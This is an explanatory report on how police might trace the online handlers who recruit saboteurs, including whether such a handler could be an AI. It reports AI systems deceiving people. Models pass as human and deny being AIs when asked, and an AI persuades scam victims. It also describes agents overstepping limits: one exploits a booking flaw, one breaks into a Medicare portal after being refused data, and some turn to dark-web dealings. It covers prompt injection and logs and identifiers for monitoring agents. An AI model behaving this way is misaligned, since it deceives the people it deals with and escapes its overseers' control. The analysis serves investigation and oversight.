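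### Faked murders and other recent cases

Hardly any published case clearly shows investigators writing to a Russian handler from an arrested recruit's account. Ukraine has come closest, by faking murders that Russia had ordered.

The best-known recent target was Denis Kapustin, who commands a unit of Russian volunteers fighting for Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence faked his death on video, with one drone flying into his minibus and a second filming the burning vehicle. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's military intelligence faked the death of Denis Kapustin* reports that the footage shows the drone striking shortly after he gets in. Russian intelligence officers believed the video and paid half a million dollars for the killing, according to ArmyInform's *Half a million dollars for a video* (2026).

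ArmyInform reported that the operation took more than a month, and that the agency says it identified both the people in Russian intelligence who ordered the murder and those who were supposed to carry it out. This is the strongest claim that a deception of this kind exposed the people giving the orders. But the agency has not said whose account it used, so an undercover officer may have accepted the contract from the start. Nor has it said how it identified the people who ordered the murder. Their offer of half a million dollars suggests that they took the person they were dealing with more seriously than Marek.

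In an earlier case in 2018, the SBU staged the murder of Arkady Babchenko, a Russian journalist living in Kyiv, and revealed less than a day later that he was alive. The man hired to kill him was cooperating with the SBU. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the SBU said Moscow had sponsored a plan to kill up to 30 people. Borys Herman, the alleged organiser in Kyiv, was able to name the man he had dealt with in Moscow because he knew him personally.

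In Odesa in 2024, officers faked the murder of the businessman Hennadiy Beibutyan, who publicly supported mobilisation, and detained the agent who was preparing it (Brovko, *Law enforcement officers simulated the murder of businessman Beibutyan*). They also learned that more activists were to be killed afterwards, according to the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) in *SSU and National Police detain agent of russian intelligence preparing murder*. The SBU blamed a Russian special service rather than a named handler. A faked murder can also be meant mainly to fool the agent who arranged it, who incriminates himself when he reports success.

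The SBU has also misled handlers through agents it had not yet arrested. The chief of staff of its own Anti-Terrorist Center had been working for the FSB since 2018. Komersant's *New details from ex-SSU employee* (2025) quotes the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, as saying officers were practically "living" in the man's phone. They used him, without his knowledge, in what the SBU called a counterintelligence "game", and did the same with an official of the State Space Agency, according to Mohylevets, in *Detained during a meeting*. This avoids the biggest weakness of a takeover, because the FSB was reading messages its own agent had written. But officers can't make an unwitting agent ask a question, and they have to leave a dangerous person free.

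Police have been more open about taking over accounts in organised crime cases. In June 2017 German police arrested the two administrators of Hansa, an online drug market, and Dutch police secretly ran the site in their place for 27 days. The Dutch police passed about 10,000 buyers' addresses to Europol. Because they had taken over the administrators' accounts, they learned about thousands of people who depended on them. A detective writing as Marek has only a recruit's account, and the handler she most wants to identify has told Marek as little as possible.

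The SBU does identify some handlers. It says it knows who directed a handyman who was spying on targets in the Kharkiv region (Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains another FSB spotter who guided russian strikes at Kharkiv region*). In a plot to kill the head of Ukraine's employers' federation, the handler is formally a suspect but still at large, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains FSB agent plotting assassination attempt*. The service has not explained how it identified these men, so their identification can't be credited to account takeovers. It is just as likely to have come from intercepted calls or from a recruit who had met his handler.

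### The law in Australia

Australia has a law written for account takeovers. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Account takeover warrants*, a magistrate can issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence carrying at least three years in prison and police need control of the account to get evidence. Officers may then change the password and lock the owner out for up to 90 days, and a magistrate can order a suspect to give them the password. If serious violence is imminent, police can start without a magistrate and get approval afterwards, which could matter a great deal on the night of an arrest. Police also don't need a foreign company's help, since they already have the suspect and his phone.

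In Australian law, a takeover means only taking control of the account. An officer who wants to write to North22 as Marek needs a separate authority, usually for a controlled operation, in which police may do things that would otherwise be crimes. The Crimes Act forbids an operation that is likely to induce someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have intended to commit, or that would seriously endanger anyone's health or safety.

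The warrant does not let officers cause anyone a permanent financial loss either. If Australian police collected a handler's payment for a faked murder, they would need another legal basis for keeping it.

Police have rarely used the power. The Australian Federal Police obtained 11 takeover warrants between September 2021 and June 2024, according to figures published by the Parliament of Australia. *Account Takeover Warrants* (Anderson, 2025) reports another four in the following year. The country's criminal intelligence agency obtained none. The published figures do not show how many of the 15 warrants involved writing to anyone.

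Jake Blight, who reviews Australia's security laws, found the power useful but called the system for issuing such warrants "not fit for purpose" because it was designed more than a century ago for physical searches (Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*). He wanted retired judges to issue the warrants, with help from independent technical advisers. The Australian Government (2025) promised only to consider this. The power was due to expire in September 2026 but now runs until 2029, according to George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts*.

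### The law in England

England has no warrant of that name. Police can ask the recruit for consent to use his phone, but that consent alone does not allow them to deceive someone with it. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, anyone who keeps up a relationship in order to obtain information secretly is a "covert human intelligence source", and police need authorisation to use one. This covers a detective writing as Marek, or Marek himself if he writes the messages for her. Sources under 18 have extra safeguards, which matters because so many recruits are teenagers.

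The leading English case on entrapment is *R v Looseley* (2001). The House of Lords held that a court should stop a prosecution if the police lured someone into a crime he would not otherwise have committed, but not if they gave him only an ordinary opportunity to commit it. North22 would have a weak claim that he was lured into ordering an arson, because he had already ordered one. Jonas might have a stronger claim if the detective, writing as Marek, pressed him to help with a second fire and he gave in after refusing twice, because she might then have created the crime herself.

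An officer can also pose as the handler. Yevgeny Smirnov, a Russian lawyer, argues that the FSB did this to a man named Tolpygin, who thought he was writing to a Ukrainian representative (Meduza, *FSB agents impersonating Ukrainians online to entrap anti-war Russians*, 2024). Smirnov calls this illegal provocation under Russian law. If he is right, the person giving the orders was working for the FSB from the beginning, and the arrest could not have led to any foreign service.

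The duty to prevent harm limits how long police can wait. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. If North22 tells Marek to burn an occupied house, police can't allow the fire to protect their source. They also can't assume the house is safe because Marek is in a cell, since North22 may give the job to a recruit unknown to police if Marek keeps making excuses. Polish officers faced a similar choice in the rail case once they learned of the planned derailment.

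### A target or a name

Taking over a recruit's account will probably rarely identify a careful handler. He has hidden his name from Marek for months and has no new reason to reveal it to a detective posing as Marek. But the detective may still learn what he wants burned next, because he has to tell his recruit the target.

**Illustration 4: which comes first.** The numbers are invented. Suppose each exchange of messages has a 10% chance of bringing a new task (a = 0.1) and a 5% chance of making the handler break off contact (q = 0.05), and that the two never happen in the same exchange. The chance of getting a task before he breaks off is

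a + a(1 − a − q) + a(1 − a − q)² + … = a/(a + q),

which is 0.1/0.15, or about 67%. Now suppose that one exchange in 500 reveals who he is. The chance of learning this before he breaks off is 0.002/0.052, or about 4%.

The calculation assumes that the chances stay the same. But the handler is probably most suspicious just after a missed report, so a detective who gets through the first day may have longer than calculated. If the handler is careful enough that no message will ever identify him, though, the 4% falls to zero however long she keeps him talking.

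The few official assessments are consistent with this. The Australian government credits takeover warrants with producing evidence of online crime and helping to identify potential victims, but does not mention finding anyone higher up. The Odesa case likewise revealed that other activists were in danger. A takeover therefore seems worth attempting mainly when another attack may be close, and less so when police only want to identify the person behind a handle.

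Announcing a success also has a drawback. By publishing its video of Kapustin's supposed death, Ukraine's military intelligence showed Russian handlers that a film of an attack proves very little. They may now want better proof before they pay, which would make ordering a murder slower but would also make the next one harder to fake.

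## Whether a recruit could tell that the handler was an AI

A detective who writes to North22 from Marek's account assumes that a person will read her messages. If software is answering, there may be nobody to identify, so she has reason to ask Marek whether his handler ever seemed like a machine. Recent experiments suggest that his answer would be very weak evidence. The messages on his phone may be better evidence, but even they might not show whether the handler was an AI.

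### The "chatbot" that groomed Dylan Earl

In October 2025 Sky News reported that a court had heard how a chatbot "groomed" Dylan Earl, who organised the Leyton arson. According to the report, which the local station Bro Radio republished, the claim came from Earl's barrister, Paul Hynes, who told the sentencing hearing that the Russians had been "trash fishing" with a Russian-language chatbot called PrivetBot. Hynes was arguing for a shorter sentence, not giving evidence about how the account worked.

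Other descriptions suggest that the handler was a person. The Record wrote of "an operator for the mercenary group", and the BBC called the account Earl's handler. Counter Terrorism Policing said only that Earl had been in contact with the Wagner Group through the account. In her remarks at the Central Criminal Court, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb referred to "anonymous recruiter proxies". She rejected the claim that Privet Bot had groomed Earl, whose main motive she took to be greed, and did not need to decide who had typed the messages or whether it was a person at all.

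The messages could have come from a person or an AI. The handler called it "a great happiness" that Earl had realised he was a "WARRIOR", which could be a Russian's phrase put through a translation program or flattery written by a language model. Earl complained on 9 April that he needed "more communication and faster work", so the handler was evidently slow to reply, but software can be slow too. Cheema-Grubb noticed that some replies showed the Russians had seen through Earl's boasting, but a language model can also recognise a boast.

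The best evidence for a human handler is OCCRP's test, in which reporters first dealt with automatic menus and then, they concluded, mostly with a person. Their conclusion was an impression formed in a chat, which is all a recruit could offer. A human operator is the likelier explanation, because nobody has published evidence of automation beyond the menus.

### Experiments with text conversations

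In a Turing test, a person tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange messages with a person and an AI at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games, and then ran 396 longer games with 205 other people.

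The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human. Guessing would give 50%. Some models were told to play a particular young person, while others were told little more than to seem human. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| AI system | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing a character | not tested | 59% |
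| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Most of them recognised ELIZA as a machine, so they were not simply guessing. People who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than others. Most interrogators made small talk. The few who typed nonsense, or told the other party to ignore its instructions, were right most often, but a recruit who hopes to be paid has little reason to type nonsense to his handler.

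These interrogators knew that one of the two was an AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, gave their participants no such warning. The 786 participants worked online in groups of three on a creative, ethical or analytical task, with AI agents posing as some of the teammates. Asked afterwards, they labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones. They suspected teammates who answered quickly or sounded scripted, but these were poor clues.

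The conversations contained better clues. In groups of two people and one AI, a statistical model picked out the AI 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The AI teammates used fewer small words such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. A recruit's phone could also hold evidence that he overlooked. But Yan and colleagues trained their model on conversations where they knew which teammates were AI, and police would have no such examples for North22.

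People can sometimes tell when they are chatting with an AI. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small experiment that put several people and AI agents in each chat room, participants usually told the two apart, though they mistook some agents for people. At least some of the agents ran on fairly small models, which may have made them easier to recognise.

### From a short chat to weeks of tasks

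*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a recruit's experience. It studied romance scams, in which a stranger befriends someone online and then draws them into a fake investment. In the seven-day experiment, the researchers told 22 volunteers that they would be chatting with two people on WhatsApp, but one of the two was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human persuaded 18%.

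Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that the AI was a person. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology. Asking directly is also a weak test. Gressel and colleagues asked three commercial models, which had instructions to stay in character, questions such as "Are you a bot?", and the models denied being an AI in all 300 trials.

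Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to find something obvious after learning the answer. Hindsight bias can explain why the volunteers felt sure, but not why so many were right, because it could just as easily have made them think the human was the AI. They had probably noticed real differences and explained them away at the time.

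A detective might therefore get useful details from Marek by raising the possibility that his handler was an AI. But the volunteers knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine, while Marek has only one handler, who may well be human. If the detective suggests an AI, Marek may start to attribute mistakes to a machine that a tired person made. It would be safer to ask first what North22 forgot, repeated or got wrong, and only then how Marek explains it.

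Weeks of paid tasks give an AI more chances to contradict itself than either kind of experiment, but messages about addresses, photos and money reveal less about their author than a conversation about his childhood would. The recruit may also be reading them in translation, as Earl did. Jones and Bergen think their students did better than the online workers because the students could ask about campus life, and a recruit shares no such background with a foreign stranger. He also wants the job to be real. Roman Lavrynovych did not ask whose house he was burning, so he was unlikely to wonder whether his handler was a person.

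### Voices and video calls

A phone call no longer proves that a handler is human, though a recruit who has had one might say it does. Martins Griķis spoke with "Alexander" by phone, and Darya Trepova with "Gestalt". In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) asked 300 people to judge short recordings. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the AI voices and 67% of the real ones. In a separate test, people who heard a real voice and its AI copy thought they were the same person about 80% of the time.

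A recruit who says the voice sounded fake is not much more reliable. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgments from 1,768 people, who correctly identified 71% of fake recordings but only 64% of real ones. The figure for real recordings was 73% in 2021, so people seem to be growing more suspicious of genuine voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that listeners who know the original speaker well may be harder to fool, but a recruit has usually heard his handler only through their online contact.

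Holding a spoken conversation is harder for an AI than reading out a sentence. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking to nine AI systems and played the recordings to 397 listeners. Depending on the system, listeners took the AI for a human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems mostly made sense, but their rhythm and emotion sounded wrong. Griķis's handler, who was often drunk on the phone in about 2022, was therefore almost certainly human. A recruit's judgement would be less reliable today, since these tests ended in September 2025 and newer systems may sound more natural.

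Video has similar problems. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 72% of deepfakes (videos altered or generated by AI) and 79% of real videos, and felt equally confident about both. Viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted more than a quarter of the fake clips as real. Both experiments used recorded clips, so they don't show how well people would spot a deepfake on a live call, where they can ask questions.

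Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that short "verification" calls with a swapped face were routine. A face swap needs a real person in front of the camera, so the caller is still human even though his identity is hidden. Even after meeting a handler in person, a recruit can't be sure who writes the messages. Laken Pavan met "Slon" in Donetsk and could testify that the man existed, but not that the same man wrote to him later.

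### Signs a recruit might notice

| Sign | Why it might suggest an AI | How people could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies at any hour | Software doesn't sleep | Colleagues work in shifts |
| Many conversations at once | One program can write to hundreds of people | A team shares the account, or one person sends replies that an AI has drafted |
| The same even style for weeks | A model can keep to one tone | Operators follow a script, or have an AI polish every message |
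| Forgotten names or invented facts | Models lose track of long chats and make things up | A new colleague hasn't read the chat, or the handler is lying |

Marek could notice three of these signs, but not the number of conversations, because he sees only his own. Police could estimate that number by comparing the phones of several recruits who dealt with the same account.

Victims of scam compounds in Southeast Asia could have had good reason to suspect a machine when they were dealing with a person. Workers there copied and pasted scripted dialogues. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Some compounds were also trying out a system in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once.

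The absence of these signs is also weak evidence that the handler was human. An AI's operator can restrict it to office hours, and spelling mistakes don't prove that a person was typing. In the *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* experiment, people misspelled words more often than the AI agents did, but the agents also made mistakes, some models more than others.

### What AI-text detectors can add

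Police could run the messages through software that looks for the statistical patterns of AI writing. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested such detectors on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked the human in 89% of the pairs, while the original interrogators did so in 55%. Police have only one conversation with North22, though, and when GPTZero classified conversations one at a time, it was right 77% of the time.

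Longer conversations were not consistently easier to classify. GPTZero also did badly on ELIZA, apparently because it had learned to recognise popular language models rather than machines in general. Hager and colleagues also used language models as judges. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, always recognised ELIZA but had trouble when an AI was playing a character, where Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%.

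**Illustration 5: what an opinion is worth.** The shares of AI handlers here are invented, but the error rates come from the experiments. The participants in Yan and colleagues' study called 31.7% of AIs and 27.6% of humans AI, so the likelihood ratio of their saying "AI" is 0.317/0.276, or about 1.15. If GPTZero is right 77% of the time about both humans and AIs, its ratio is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. If one handler in ten is an AI, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and a recruit's "AI" raises them to

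1/9 × 1.15 ≈ 0.13,

which is a probability of about 11%.

| Evidence | Probability of an AI if one handler in ten is | Probability of an AI if half of handlers are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| The recruit thinks so | 11% | 53% |
| The detector indicates AI | 27% | 77% |

A recruit's opinion is very weak evidence of whether the handler was an AI. An AI detector's result is stronger evidence, but if AI handlers are rare, most of the handlers it flags will still be human.

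The detector could be less reliable on a handler's real messages. Hager and colleagues tested conversations in which either a person or an AI had written all of one side, and did not test translated or edited ones. Some messages are also too short to analyse, such as the single word "Excellent" that Earl received after the fire.

Translation makes a detector's result harder to interpret. If North22 writes in Russian and Marek translates the messages with an app, police need the Russian originals, because software chose the English words. If North22 has a language model translate his messages before he sends them, the detector may correctly find AI text in a conversation that a person directed throughout. A person who rewrites an AI's draft may also remove the patterns that the detector looks for, along with those used in tests of authorship.

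### Three cases that look the same to a recruit

Even if a detector that never made mistakes showed that an AI had written every word from North22, police would still have three possibilities to consider.

| Case | Who decided to burn the vans | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| A human using AI to write | The man running the account | Drafted messages for him to send |
| An AI running a human's plan | Someone who gave the AI its instructions | Found Marek, instructed him and paid him |
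| An AI pursuing its own aims | The AI | All of this, and chose the target |

In each case Marek reads that he will get $2,000 if the vans burn by Friday. If he asks for more money, North22 may tell him that the boss has refused, whether or not there is a boss. Marek can't be sure from the target who is behind the job, because an AI with aims of its own could pose as a Russian officer as easily as a telephone scammer can pose as the FSB.

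In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the models seemed much less human when nobody had given them a character to play. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps not as good at working out how to do so. An AI acting without human help might therefore have been easier to recognise. This is weak evidence about newer models. Even without a character, GPT-4.5 passed for the human in more than a third of its games.

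The first case already happens routinely in the scam compounds. Gressel and colleagues heard of AI handling the first contact with victims, but not of an AI running a whole scam. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to the models. In Kharkiv in 2024, a Telegram bot gave a would-be attacker his instructions. This resembled the second case in a simpler form, since the software passed on a plan that people had presumably made.

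One account can also switch between these cases. In the compounds, junior workers build the victim's trust, then hand the conversation to senior staff, who take the money. If a sabotage handler worked the same way, an AI might answer Marek's first questions and a person might take over when they began discussing arson. Marek could then be right that he had dealt with an AI, even though his orders came from a person.

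## What an arrest could reveal about an AI handler

Even if detectives could prove that software wrote every message Marek received from North22, he could tell them no more about an AI than about an equally careful man. But software has to run on a computer that somebody owns and pays for, which can create records that would not exist if a man had typed the messages on his phone.

So far this is hypothetical. Nobody has published a case of an AI recruiting saboteurs for aims of its own. Existing products and incidents each cover only part of a handler's work.

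### What AI agents can already do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software, with little supervision. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from customers who pay $100 a month to those who pay $20.

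AI agents can also hire people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. The client, who may be a person or an AI agent, sets a task, a place and the proof required, and the site holds the money until the client approves the proof. Handlers on Telegram follow much the same steps. The site suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. Such jobs are nearly always innocent, but many saboteurs started with similar ones.

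*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job adverts public on the site on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 were posted through connections meant for software. The number posted by AI could be higher or lower, because a person can use such a connection and a program can use the ordinary web page. The researchers classed 12 adverts as reconnaissance or verification, with median pay of $10.

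Hiring people this way does not always work. Of the 37 adverts marked as completed, 35 listed no worker. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. RentAHuman says on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that its live projects include a laundromat managed by an AI.

Some AI agents look for money themselves. In September 2026, agents from a start-up called iLands emailed strangers several times a day to offer their services. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that the agents needed income to buy more tokens, the units AI companies bill by. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as doing useless tasks and then begging for money. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports a more harmful incident,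 disclosed by AISI, a government institute that tests AI models.

An AI has also encouraged a violent crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed, and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. But Chail already had the plan, and the chatbot did not recruit or pay him.

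### What Marek could tell police

The argument that questioning a recruit would reveal little about an AI handler has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A recruit who has never met his handler knows only what came through the channel between them.
2. An AI handler need send no more through that channel than a human handler would.
3. So the recruit's testimony need reveal no more about an AI handler than about a human one.

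Some recruits have met their handlers in person or knew them before the war. No recruit could have known an AI handler in either way, so police would lose this source of information. If the AI hired someone to meet Marek in a car park, Marek could describe that person, who might know as little about North22 as he does.

The claim that an AI handler need only send written messages is hard to dispute. A recruit needs a target, a deadline, a price and a way to send proof, and "EL" provided all of these in writing. An AI can't hand over a bag of materials in person, but a handler in Moscow can't either and has to use hiding places and middlemen.

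RentAHuman's adverts support the argument. The site labelled 300 of the 303 as coming from a human, including all 99 that had arrived through software connections. Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that workers could not reliably tell whether a person or software had hired them.

The conclusion holds for a competent AI, but a badly built one might paste part of its own instructions into a message. Human handlers also let details slip, and those details are more likely to be true. "Alexander", who ran the Latvian recruits, may have been a cook from Dnipro, whereas an AI would have to invent a home town. On average, Marek's testimony would probably be a little less useful if North22 were an AI.

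However, the argument only covers testimony. RentAHuman's workers could not tell who had hired them, but the site's servers gave each client an identifier that showed which kind of connection it had used. Even a worker who knew nothing about his employer could tell police which company to ask for information.

### Three places where the software could run

The trail therefore need not end at North22's username. An AI needs computing power, accounts and money, and each leaves records with someone. Which records police can get depends mainly on where the model runs.

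| | On an AI company's servers | Downloaded, on rented machines | Where no cooperative party has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Instructions, messages and actions, for as long as the company keeps them | Customer and traffic records, and chats on the disk if police copy it in time | Only what Telegram, exchanges and recruits hold |
| Payments | Subscription or usage bill | Rental bill | Perhaps hardware purchases |
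| Model copies | The company has the exact version | A copy on the disk, perhaps altered | None, unless someone seizes a machine |
| Who could stop it | The company | The hosting firm | Whoever controls the machines, while others can only block its accounts |

An AI company that hosts a model processes everything the model reads and writes. OpenAI also provides the machines that its Dot agents use. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). If OpenAI keeps a record of an approval, that record is evidence that a person agreed to the action.

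Police would first have to find out which company to ask, because Marek knows only a Telegram handle. Telegram might supply an IP address that belongs to a data centre. Or detectives could give Marek's messages to the large AI companies and ask each to search its logs for the same words. This would work only if the company had kept the text and nobody had edited or translated it afterwards. Even a match might lead to an account in a false name, paid for with a stolen card.

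Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it on rented machines. The developer then receives none of the messages. The hosting firm knows who rented the machine, how they paid and when it exchanged data, but normally doesn't monitor what the machine is doing. If police reach the machine while it is still running, its disk may hold the wallet keys, the instructions and chats with every recruit. Once the rental ends, the firm may give the disk space to another customer, so police may have only days to recover the data.

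Investigators would have the least chance of progress if the model ran on machines that police would not be allowed to examine, such as an intelligence service's own computers in Moscow. Polish prosecutors would then be in much the same position as they are with Mikhail Mirgorodsky, the alleged "Andrii". They could only investigate and block the accounts the AI uses to deal with other people, and it could open new ones.

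An AI acting without human help would find it hard to reach such a place, because someone has to buy the machines and supply the electricity. It would more likely rent computing power or break into other people's computers. The owner of a hacked computer would probably cooperate once he learned what it was being used for.

### Marek's arrest with a human and an AI handler

Suppose Marek has burned the same vans for the same $2,000, and police have his phone.

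| Evidence | If North22 is a man | If North22 is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marek's account of the task and pay | What he read and remembers | The same |
| Facts about the handler's life | Sometimes true | Invented |
| Writing style | May point to one person | Points to a model that many people use |
| Working hours | Weak evidence of a time zone | Almost none, unless a person approves the messages |
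| Payments | A wallet, perhaps an exchange account | The same, plus bills for the model or machines |
| Connection address | A home, a phone or a VPN | Perhaps a data centre |
| How he or it planned the fire | Mostly in his head | Possibly in a log |
| Other recruits | On his phone, if police ever get it | Possibly in the same log |
| Someone to put on trial | The man, if he is within reach | Whoever set it up, if anyone did |

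The log is by far the biggest gain. A human handler's phone is usually in Russia, and his reasons for choosing a target may never have been written down. But if he has an American company's model do the work, his instructions pass through that company's servers, even if he never leaves Moscow. Police could then read North22's conversations with recruits who deleted their own copies, and learn about recruits they had not yet found. The log might also contain notes the model wrote while planning, though these aren't always a reliable account of why it acted.

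The biggest loss is that police can't arrest or extradite an AI. They could offer a captured human handler a shorter sentence for naming his superior, but they can't make that offer to software. Arresting a human handler also stops him from working, while switching off one copy of an AI may leave others running, and detectives might not know how many there are.

Copies also make it harder to link cases by writing style, because unrelated people may be using the same model.

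**Illustration 6: what a matching style is worth.** The numbers are invented. Two recruits in different countries have messages in the same style. Before comparing the messages, police thought there was a 10% chance that one operation had hired both, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose messages from a single operation would match 90% of the time, and those of two unrelated human handlers only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90, and the new odds are

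1/9 × 90 = 10,

or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

Now suppose the handlers are AIs, and that two unrelated operations would match a third of the time because they use the same model. The ratio drops to 0.9/(1/3), or 2.7, and the new odds are

1/9 × 2.7 = 0.3,

a probability of about 23%. Police who treated the match as they would with human handlers could wrongly merge two separate groups.

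Even after police find the person who set up the AI, they may not know whose aim the fire served. An agent can pursue an ordinary goal by means its user never asked for. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes one that found the class full and exploited a flaw in the booking system to jump the queue. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which agents ran small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and the choices that could relieve it were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web.

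Suppose the owner of a rival delivery firm told his AI agent only to win more customers, and the agent decided on its own to hire Marek to burn the vans. Krook discusses this kind of case and adds that an outsider could also have planted instructions in something the agent read. The log is the only evidence likely to show which of these happened.

### Taking over Marek's account

A detective who writes to an AI handler while posing as Marek might have a better chance of learning who is behind it than she would with a human handler. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, a weakness known as prompt injection. She could try to use this to make North22 repeat the instructions it was given, which a careful human would never do. But a model may invent instructions it never had, and an operator could have given it a false set to reveal, so she would have to check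 any instructions she obtained.

An AI could also be harder to deceive than the human handlers who kept writing after an arrest. It could search the local news every few minutes and compare the spelling in each new message with that in Marek's earlier ones. If all its copies share what they learn, one mistake by the detective could end contact with every recruit at once.

English law on undercover sources might also apply differently to an AI handler. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act defines such a source partly by a relationship with "a person", and software is not one. The detective would be wise to get authorisation anyway, since she can't be sure that only software is answering.

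If a company hosts the model, police could monitor the handler directly instead of using one recruit's account. With a court's permission, the company might keep the agent running while officers read what it wrote to everyone. Like the Dutch police takeover of the Hansa drug market, this would raise the question of how long police can let a dangerous operation continue.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

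All of this depends on a company finding the right records and sharing them. Until it does, outsiders may know little, as a June 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows.

The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Services Australia. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

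OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based largely on Guardian reports.

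Services Australia could check for itself that the website had a security hole, but it had to rely on OpenAI to learn that an AI had used it and what task the AI had been doing. OpenAI also reported finding no evidence of access to patient records. That may well be true, but the company was reviewing its own agent. The known extent of the problem grew from four government systems to at least six sites.

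OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic said it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026). Here too, only the company could search the records behind its account.

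Detectives investigating Marek's fire would have one advantage, since burnt vans are hard to overlook. But they would have no reason to contact an AI company unless they suspected that North22 was an AI. The company could warn police before the fire if someone there was looking for such conversations and found this one in time.

### Proposals for tracing AI agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues consider three measures: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. An identifier would accompany an agent's interactions, so that people would know they were dealing with an AI and investigators could find out who was responsible for it. RentAHuman's servers already assign something similar, which the site could easily show to workers.

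A criminal would not attach an accurate identifier to North22. Exchanges and marketplaces could refuse agents that lack one, but an AI might then pose as a human customer. Identifiers would help more with agents that go wrong while doing legitimate work, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

Marketplaces could also screen adverts. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven rules flagged 52 of the 303, with one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same adverts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Screening could also miss requests that contain no suspicious words, such as one for a photo of a loading bay.

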